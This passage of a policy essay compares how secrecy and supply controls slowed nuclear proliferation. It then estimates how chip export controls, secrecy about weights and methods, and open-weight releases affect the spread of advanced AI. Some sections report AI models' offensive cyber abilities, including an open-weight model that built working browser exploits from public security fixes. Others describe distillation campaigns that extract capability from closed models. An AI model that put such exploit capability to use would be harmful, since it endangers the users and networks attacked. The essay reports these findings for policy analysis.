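American secrecy is a poor explanation for the slowdown. It was strictest between 1946 and 1954, when the Soviet Union and Britain finished their first bombs quickly. Much of reactor science was public by 1955 and much of centrifuge design by 1960, yet projects then became slower. Hymans also points out that most of the states that began after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years. Relative poverty, stricter export controls or bad management could still have slowed them.

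#### Supply controls

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe makes the broadest case for supply controls in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She argues that states get the bomb more easily when suppliers compete for their business, because a buyer can then demand better technology and weaker conditions. Great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, but only if their own rivalry is not too intense.

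India's early reactor purchases illustrate the first half of this argument. India signed an agreement with France in 1951 and told other suppliers enough about it to worry them. A British official complained that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". Britain supplied the design of the Apsara reactor a few years later. In July 1955, while American officials were arranging to supply another reactor, Bhabha visited Moscow and left them unsure whether he had reached an agreement there. Pakistan had much less bargaining power in the late 1970s, when France withdrew from supplying it with a reprocessing plant under American pressure.

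Gheorghe tested her theory with a list of the suppliers of the world's 1,699 research reactors, power reactors, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. She plotted their number over time beside the number of nuclear states and used three countries as detailed case studies. This method can show that two trends moved together, but not how many years the controls added to a project.

| Period | Gheorghe's description | New nuclear states | Average gap |
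|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Intense rivalry, no cartel | 7 | 1 every 4 years |
| 1975–90 | Milder rivalry, cartel | 2 | 1 every 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One great power, stronger cartel | 1 | 1 in 24 years |

The apparent effect of the cartel in 1975–90 depends largely on which states are counted in the first group. The seven early states include the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, none of which bought the plants for its first bomb on the nuclear market. Without them, the early rate falls to four new states in 30 years, almost the same as the two in 16 years for 1975–90. Only the period after 1990 then looks clearly different. However, Gheorghe counts twelve states that had or wanted the ability to make a bomb between 1975 and 1980. Few of them got one, which is better evidence for her theory than the number of new nuclear states alone.

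Pakistan got the bomb after the suppliers had organised, partly because the United States wanted its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and waived sanctions. This fits the theory's claim that rivalry undermines control, but not its description of 1975–90 as a period of mild rivalry. Gheorghe also counts sales of whole facilities but not the trade in components, through which Pakistan equipped its enrichment plant.

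Gheorghe expects the suppliers' cartel to weaken as the world returns to having several great powers. The great powers disagreed over Iran in September 2026, when the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three of the board's 35 members voted in favour, while China, Russia and Niger voted against, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). But one vote is weak evidence about export controls, and North Korea is still the only state to have joined the nuclear powers since 1990.

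In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), Koch argues that controls can delay a state's programme even when they do not stop it. This claim fits the individual programmes better than the idea that controls either work or fail. Pakistan got its bomb, but it first had to find parts and middlemen in several countries.

#### Management

Hymans blames the slowdown on management, particularly on leaders who interfere with their scientists because weak state institutions allow it. On this view, a government can ruin its own project by trying to hurry it. He also considers technology, political will, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, alliances, military threats and money, but concludes that none of them explains the slowdown satisfactorily.

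The theory fits Libya well, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also blames weak state institutions in *Unclear Physics* (2016), her history of the Iraqi and Libyan projects. It fits China and India less well. China's leaders interfered constantly in the late 1950s, yet China had a bomb in under ten years. India took ten years by Hymans's count, even though it was the only state on his list with ready access to separated fissile material when it began, but it lost most of that time to political hesitation rather than poor management. It is also hard to judge how well a government treated its scientists without being influenced by whether they succeeded.

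Koch tested the role of institutions statistically, using data on every country since 1939. Her models estimate what makes a government more likely to start a project or speed up an existing one. States with a nuclear-armed rival or experience of running reactors were more likely to start a project. Among states that already had one, those with more independent nuclear agencies were more likely to speed it up, and those with weaker civilian control over the military were less likely to.

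These results support Hymans's view that domestic institutions matter, but they do not measure how long a bomb takes. Deciding to accelerate also does not necessarily make a project faster. Pakistan decided to speed up in 1975 and again in 1977, but did not have highly enriched uranium until 1983. Similarly, reactor experience made states more likely to start a project in Koch's analysis, but Hymans finds no sign that it made the later projects quick.

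#### Outside help

States that got the most help from foreign governments did not finish fastest. China and Israel took almost ten years, while France built its own plants and took five. But China and Israel had far fewer trained people than France, and governments that can manage alone have less reason to ask for a whole plant, so the comparison does not show that the help slowed them down.

Statistical studies of assistance have the same difficulty. Kroenig found that states receiving sensitive nuclear assistance are more likely to get the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation also makes weapons programmes more likely. Both try to control for other differences between states, but suppliers choose recipients partly for reasons that no dataset records. Montgomery argues in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that assistance can hold a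 project back, and he thinks Khan's centrifuge designs did so in Pakistan.

Outside help can plausibly speed up a weaker state's programme or slow it down, depending on what the state receives. Soviet machines gave China a route to enriched uranium that was years ahead of its plutonium route. Pakistan had stolen blueprints for a machine that was difficult to build, but they didn't include the knowledge needed to build it. A complete plant with training saves a weaker state more time than documents do, and supply controls can prevent that kind of help most easily.

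#### Sanctions and states that never started

Nicholas Miller gives a different reason for the poor record of later projects in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s, American laws made sanctions against states seeking the bomb much more likely. Miller studied countries between 1950 and 2000 and argues that this threat deterred states that depended on the United States from starting at all. The states that started anyway were mostly isolated and had less to lose, so sanctions look ineffective if we study only the sanctioned countries.

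If Miller is right, sanctions could have lengthened the average project without slowing any of them. Suppose two states want a bomb, and the well-run one would need six years to build it and the badly run one 20. If the threat of sanctions stops the well-run state from starting, the average rises from 13 years to 20, even though the badly run state takes no longer than before. South Korea and Taiwan are plausible examples of capable states that gave up under American pressure, but both had already begun.

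Secrecy could have had a similar effect by convincing some states that a bomb was beyond them. Those states would not appear in Hymans's data, however long secrecy delayed them. They would most likely have been weaker states, since the Soviet Union was always going to try once Hiroshima had shown that a bomb worked. But states with little interest in a bomb would also be missing from the data. In Kemp's study, most of the countries that learned to make centrifuges never built a bomb, so lack of ability is not the usual reason for going without one.

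### What secrecy and supply controls cost each state

Comparisons across countries cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of wealth, management and changing export controls. Evidence from inside each programme is more useful because it sometimes shows what the staff were waiting for. These are rough estimates of how long each state's first bomb was delayed.

| State | Secrecy | Supply controls |
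|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Months | About a year |
| Britain | About a year | Little |
| France | Some months, a year at most | Unclear, because uranium was short before there was a decision |
| China | Part of the one to two years lost when Soviet help ended | The rest of those one to two years |
| Israel | Little | A year at most |
| India | Very little | Almost none before 1974 |
| Pakistan | A year or two, mostly for lack of practical knowledge | One to three years |
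| North Korea | Little, except perhaps on the weapon itself | Unknown |

South Africa is missing because there is too little evidence to separate the two effects in its case. North Korea's freeze delayed its first test by an estimated five to eight years, but the freeze was a negotiated agreement with inspectors, so it should not count as an ordinary export control.

The Soviet Union lost only months to American secrecy, mainly because its spies got the bomb's design and many of the main ideas. Perfect secrecy might have delayed it by another one to two years. No other state on the list had comparable spies inside the American programme, so the small Soviet delay reflects espionage as much as Soviet industry.

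Britain, an American ally, probably lost more time to secrecy than the Soviet Union did. This is the best comparison available because both countries took the plutonium route in the same years, copied the same American design and faced the same secrecy about production plants. Secrecy may have delayed Britain more because Britain had more to lose from an end to cooperation. But the difference is only about six months to a year, and the estimates are too imprecise to make it certain. France lost less time than Britain, probably because it built its plants later, when more had been published.

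The record does not show that secrecy delayed the weaker states much longer than it delayed the Soviet Union. Pakistan lost a year or two, the longest delay in the table that can be attributed to missing knowledge alone. Some of that delay came from a lack of tacit knowledge that no government had deliberately withheld.

Pakistan's loss looks even smaller as a share of the whole project. It lost a year or two out of 11 to 14 years, which is between 7 and 18%. Britain lost about 18%, and the Soviet Union about 12% if "months" means six months. Secrecy may therefore have delayed Pakistan by more years simply because everything took longer there.

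No weaker state tried to build a bomb under the strict secrecy of 1946 to 1954. By the time India, Pakistan and North Korea built their plants, much of the knowledge was public or for sale. Israel got it from France even earlier. These states lost little time, which may mean that secrecy does little to slow weaker states, or only that they began after most of the secrets had got out. In 1964 Union Carbide's engineers thought that secrecy could stop the least industrialised states from building a centrifuge plant at all, but no state's programme gave that forecast a fair test.

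*Supply controls against the main rival and allies.* The uranium shortage probably delayed the Soviet bomb by about a year, a quarter of the project's length. Britain had ore from the Congo and managed without American helium. France's uranium shortage overlapped with years when no French government wanted a bomb, so its effect is unknown.

Pakistan probably lost more years to supply controls than the Soviet Union did, though the estimated ranges overlap and the delay was no larger as a share of the project's length. India lost almost no time before its 1974 test because it had already bought what it needed. After the test, the controls hurt its power reactors more than its weapons. Controls therefore seem to have mattered most when a state still needed equipment that it could neither make nor buy elsewhere.

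Some of these effects are easier to separate than others. Britain and the Soviet Union can be compared in the same decade, and India can be compared before and after its suppliers cut it off. The Soviet Union withdrew people, papers and machines from China together, so dividing China's delay between secrecy and supply controls would be guesswork. The effects are no easier to separate for the projects that began after 1970, taken as a group. Those projects faced stricter controls, but most of the states behind them were also poorer or more isolated than the early nuclear powers, and only three of the projects are known to have succeeded.

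## What the nuclear record implies for AI

Secrecy about ideas delayed most of the states that built a bomb by about a year or less. Making plutonium or enriched uranium took years, even for states that had the designs. People often argue that because secrecy and supply controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, similar measures would slow the spread of advanced AI. This assumes that AI has something as scarce and as hard to copy as fissile material. If it doesn't, controls would probably delay the spread of AI less than they delayed the spread of the bomb.

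A developer trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training takes many specialised chips, and better methods get more out of each chip. The finished weights are a computer file. Most leading American developers keep that file private and sell access to the "closed" model over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights as an "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run. A government that wants to slow AI development in other countries could therefore restrict chips, methods, weights or access.

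### How long secrets would last

In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that American companies should protect their model weights and, more urgently, their methods, because researchers work out the methods years before anyone trains the model that uses them. He estimates that better methods make a given amount of computing about three times as effective each year. Keeping several years of this progress secret, he writes, could be worth as much to American companies as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He guesses that export controls on chips perhaps triple China's computing costs, but the controls would achieve little if the methods leaked.

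Aschenbrenner wants the lead mainly for safety. A country one or two years ahead can spend six months checking that a powerful system is safe, but a lead of a month or two is too short for that. He also thinks secrecy is feasible, since perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know in detail how a breakthrough works. Some trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

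Ord is less hopeful. Judging by the wartime American and British programmes, he expects key ideas to leak within roughly two months to two years, even from a group as secure as Los Alamos. A developer that postponed safety work until the end would have almost no lead left for it, so he concludes that safety research has to happen alongside other development work. He accepts that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, such as recruits who sympathised with communism, but he guesses that spying will stay effective and that companies in peacetime will find secrets even harder to keep.

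These two views disagree more about how long secrets last than about how much they are worth. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a secret method is worth about 1.2 times as much computing power if it leaks after two months, about 10 times as much after two years, and 100 times as much after four years. The nuclear record supports Ord's shorter range, at least for a main rival that spies seriously. Aschenbrenner's own example, the withholding of Fermi's graphite measurement from the Germans, is weak evidence that secrets last longer, because Soviet physicists published a similar result in 1940.

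Aschenbrenner also predicted that the gaps between countries, and between closed and open-weight models, would grow dramatically within a couple of years unless the methods leaked. By late 2026 the gaps had not grown dramatically. Either the methods leaked or Chinese researchers found good ones themselves, and we cannot tell which from measurements of the gap.

### Controlling chips and weights

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat advanced chips somewhat like fissile material, with tracked shipments, inventories and built-in features that reveal a chip's location. They also want developers to guard their models' weights and make the models detect and refuse malicious requests, much as companies that synthesise DNA screen orders for known pathogens.

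Their nonproliferation plan is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, while for superpowers they rely on deterrence. This makes the plan easier to defend than a general policy of stopping AI from spreading, because a terrorist group has no chip industry and could hardly hide a large computing centre. But the nuclear record provides little evidence about terrorists, since every programme compared so far belonged to a state.

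*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) rejects the comparison because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, has no input that a group of suppliers can reliably keep from everyone else, and gains value gradually as its performance improves, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a state's position. Horowitz and Kahn would rather adapt the bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications. They accept that export controls give the controlling country "a window of time" and think the real question is how to use it. "A window of time" is also a good description of what controls provided in the nuclear cases.

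### Chips compared with fissile material

Chips are scarcer than Horowitz and Kahn suggest when they say AI has no excludable input. They note that Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, that it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and that Nvidia dominates design. They expect Chinese companies to catch up in time, but Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Advanced chips are therefore much harder to copy than a simple centrifuge, which took the countries in Kemp's study two years on average.

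However, controls on chips are easier to get around than controls on fissile material in at least two ways. A developer can rent chips in another country without importing any, and Chinese companies have done this on a large scale. The number of chips needed for a given capability also falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a first bomb has stayed within a narrow range. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, expected eight more states to be able to get the bomb by 1973. Only two more, China and Israel, had it by then. McNamara also expected the cost to fall by a factor of two to five shortly after 1973. If the cost of an AI capability falls three-fold a year, it would fall by that much in 8 to 18 months.

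Permitting civilian uses while preventing military ones is also harder for chips than for nuclear material. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that nuclear nonproliferation is easier because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so suppliers can sell it fuel on condition that it does neither. India's 1974 device showed that this line was never entirely clear, but AI has no comparable line. A company can use the same chips to train a model that writes software and one that finds ways to break into it, and often a single model does both.

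### Stolen weights compared with a stolen design

A thief could gain much more from stealing an AI model than from stealing a bomb design. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's account of the implosion bomb but still had to make its own plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it at almost no cost. Aschenbrenner compares stealing the weights to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos.

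The need for tacit knowledge would also give less protection than it did with centrifuges. A state with stolen weights needs chips and engineers who can run the software, and such engineers are common because companies around the world run open-weight models. Training a better model takes rarer skills. Aschenbrenner accepted that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would do little for China without the methods behind it.

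In late 2026, a Chinese developer that stole a leading American model would gain perhaps six months, because Chinese developers are roughly that far behind. Aschenbrenner worries much more about a future model that can do AI research by itself. A rival that stole such a model could use it to improve its own methods, so the theft might speed up all its later AI development, which no stolen document did for a bomb programme.

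Good security can slow down the work it protects, as compartmentalization did in the Manhattan Project. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies are far from having security that could withstand a state, and that introducing it would slow their research a lot. Aschenbrenner replies that the United States is better off progressing at 90% speed than making progress that China immediately steals. A task force of about 40 people from across the industry has begun working to make the highest level of protection available to American laboratories within three years, as its co-leader describes in *Security*.

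### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

A state that builds a crude atomic bomb becomes a nuclear power, and it remains one even if American bombs are better. But AI capabilities keep improving, so a state that matches today's best model in two years will still be two years behind. Controls may achieve only a steady lag in a contest between two great powers, though that may be enough.

A steady lag is less useful against misuse, because an open model's capabilities can be dangerous even when closed models are more capable. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, includes an example from October 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

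Uren (2026) goes further and argues that progress in open-weight models makes it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. This seems too strong, because a few months' delay gives defenders time to use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses first, although this helps only if they do so.

### Companies compared with a state project

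The Manhattan Project had one customer, which also controlled its staff and publications. AI companies have to sell access to their models, which reveals information. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

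Debris from nuclear tests also revealed information, but tests were rare and showed little about how to make plutonium. An AI company cannot completely stop information from leaking through its users and stay in business, because blocking too many suspicious users also means losing honest ones.

Companies also lose people more easily than Los Alamos did. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone credited on a Google paper about its Gemini model to offer them jobs. This is hearsay, but no law kept those researchers from accepting. An AI company can also publish a whole model, while a contractor that published a bomb design in 1950 would have broken the law.

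### How long a smaller budget delays a state

A simple calculation shows how fast an AI capability might reach a poorer state. Suppose the leader can just afford to train a certain model today, and the cost of training an equally capable one falls by a factor of *r* each year. A state whose budget is *B* times smaller can then afford it after *t* years, where

*t* = ln *B* / ln *r*.

For a state with a hundredth of the leader's budget, *t* is about 4.2 years if costs fall three-fold a year and about 2.6 years if they fall six-fold. The three-fold rate is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate for better methods alone. The six-fold rate only illustrates what might happen if chips also became much cheaper. If someone leaks the weights, the state has the capability almost at once, whatever its budget.

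Secrecy could change the result either by delaying the follower's access to each new method by a year or by slowing the fall in the follower's costs, here from a factor of three a year to a factor of two.

| Follower's budget | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 3-fold, methods a year late | Slowed to 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
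| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 5.2 years | 6.6 years |

If secrecy only makes methods arrive a year late, it delays every state by that year, which more than doubles a strong rival's lag but adds only a quarter to a weak state's. If secrecy instead slows the fall in costs, it delays a weak state by almost two and a half years and a strong rival by only about five months. The strong rival's delay may be even shorter, because it has more researchers who can find new methods themselves. So secrecy would delay weaker states more only if it lasted long enough to keep them from learning new methods at the normal pace, and in the 1940s it did not last that long.

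The same calculation applies to chip controls. If they triple the price a state pays for computing, they delay the state by one year at the three-fold rate, or by about seven months at the six-fold rate.

Above all, the calculation leaves out the cost of running a model once someone has trained or stolen it. One copy costs little to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of models on a simulated attack on a company network. One long attempt cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a million attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $46 million, and the state would also have to find the chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster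 than supply.

A state with stolen weights and a hundredth of the leader's chips could run only about a hundredth as many copies. That might be enough to plan a cyberattack, but it would severely limit the state's ability to automate AI research, the use of stolen weights that Aschenbrenner fears most. Chip controls could therefore still matter after the weights had leaked, whereas export controls do little against a state that already has a bomb.

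The formula also ignores differences in skill and data, and assumes that a follower has to train its own model from scratch. A comparison from Epoch AI suggests that followers can be much faster than the formula predicts. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, for Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's general capability index, at 150 and 148 points. By the formula, a developer with an eleventh of the computing power should have needed about 2.2 years to catch up at the three-fold rate.

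Some of that difference may be an error, since Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 less efficiently than it could have. But a follower knows which approaches have worked and can learn from the leader's published results and from its models' answers. The Soviet Union learned much less from Hiroshima, which showed that a bomb was possible.

### Measured lags

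Epoch AI measured how long leading AI capabilities take to become available to everyone through open-weight models. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date on which that day's best open-weight model would have roughly matched the best model of any kind. The average lag was four months, or six months under a stricter test that required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score.

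AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as models from four months earlier. It did as well on the longer attacks as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

| Source | Skills tested | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
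| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | Cyber | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Open-weight models tested by July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag has grown slightly. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed by July, but Epoch's October figure is near the top of AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, so it is unclear whether the cyber lag has grown since July.

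The true lag is probably somewhat longer than four months. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, finds that the gap is almost twice as long as such tests suggest, which would make it nearly eight months. Epoch adds that its index omits some closed models because their developers have not released them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, warns that both CAISI and Epoch test models with simple standard tools instead of the ones developers train them to use, so neither measures exactly what a skilled user could do.

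Even a lag of eight months is far shorter than the 4.2 years in the example, because a poor state doesn't have to train these models. Chinese companies with much larger budgets train them and release the weights for free. France's help to Israel was similar, but that was a secret sale to a single country, whereas an open-weight release is available to every state on the same day and can't be taken back.

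### What chip controls have delayed in China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it stopped Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates, and many then rented computing power abroad, especially in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for large rentals of this kind. Companies that already provide them need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

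Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says that Chinese developers had for some time been only about six months behind American ones. The earlier controls therefore delayed them by at most about six months, unless they would otherwise have been ahead of the Americans. That is possible, since China has plenty of engineers and energy, but it would be surprising. The delay was shorter if money or secrecy explains part of the gap.

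The controls of 2022–2026 were also leaky. The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. The small delay was therefore the effect of partial controls, and tighter ones might cause a longer delay.

We can use the earlier formula to estimate how much more. At the three-fold rate, losing a quarter of its computing power would delay China as a whole by about three months, and losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the delay to about six and a half months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months, about three more than before, which agrees fairly well with this estimate. The agreement is not strong evidence, because both estimates are rough and a real company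 cannot replace lost chips as smoothly as the formula assumes.

Individual companies expect longer delays. Moonshot rents most of its computing power abroad and has been releasing a major model about every six months. People familiar with its operations told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all overseas access. One estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tencent also announced a delay to its next model, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

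Most of these delays were still forecasts in early December, two weeks after the rule took effect. The reports of them came largely from unnamed people close to companies that had a reason to blame Washington for missed dates. One of these sources said that American safeguards against distillation had also delayed GLM-5.5, before the rule could have had any effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such safeguards mostly affect updates to existing models, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs needed for new flagships.

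Chinese companies are already adapting. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says the new model matches others three or four times as large. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Hindustan Times. If that works, it will show that China can train a leading model without Nvidia. But China also needs to make enough chips, and it has trouble making the advanced memory they require. CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, makes a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

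Chinese production may take years to replace what China can no longer get abroad, as India's heavy-water plants did after 1974. Paul Triolo, a consultant, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

### Who would lose the most time

Secrecy about methods would probably delay China, the main rival, by between Ord's two months and two years, and more likely by less than a year. Spying is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years, but the Soviets had to build an industry before they could use what they learned. Chinese developers can try a new method in weeks. China also has many strong researchers, who would find some methods without any leak.

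Chip controls target China directly and leave most other countries free to buy chips. If the controls tripled China's costs, as Aschenbrenner guessed, they would delay it by about a year. That is within the range estimated for secrecy, so these estimates cannot establish whether secrecy or chip controls would delay China more. Within China, the controls hurt smaller companies most. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, are first in line for Chinese ones and earn money from other businesses. Smaller companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have to keep releasing models to raise funds.

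*Allies.* An ally can buy chips but may still lose access to closed models it had counted on. Britain had a similar experience in 1946, when the United States excluded it from American nuclear work and set it back about a year. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* reports that American developers give only a few hundred approved organisations access to their most capable models for cyber work. A hospital or power company in a friendly country that is not on the list has to wait for an open-weight model with similar capabilities, which currently takes four to seven months or somewhat longer. China was never going to be on the list, so this kind of secrecy takes more from allies than from the main rival.

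*Weaker states.* Secrecy about methods hardly affects a state that isn't trying to train a leading model. As long as developers in other countries publish their weights, such a state is months behind, and being poor doesn't set it back further until it wants to run many copies. If those developers stopped publishing, it would have to train its own model or steal one. Its lag could then grow from months to the 4.2 years of the example, and to more than six if secrecy also slowed the spread of new methods. Weaker states therefore have by far the most to lose from effective secrecy. The nuclear cases provide little evidence of this because no weaker state tried to build a bomb while secrecy was strictest.

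That makes weaker states dependent on decisions in Beijing and Washington that are not mainly about them. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek make many of the leading open-weight models and are among the Chinese companies most exposed to the new chip rule. If Moonshot's next model is six months late, every country waiting to download it waits six months longer. The Chinese government could have a larger effect by deciding that its companies' best models are too valuable to give away.
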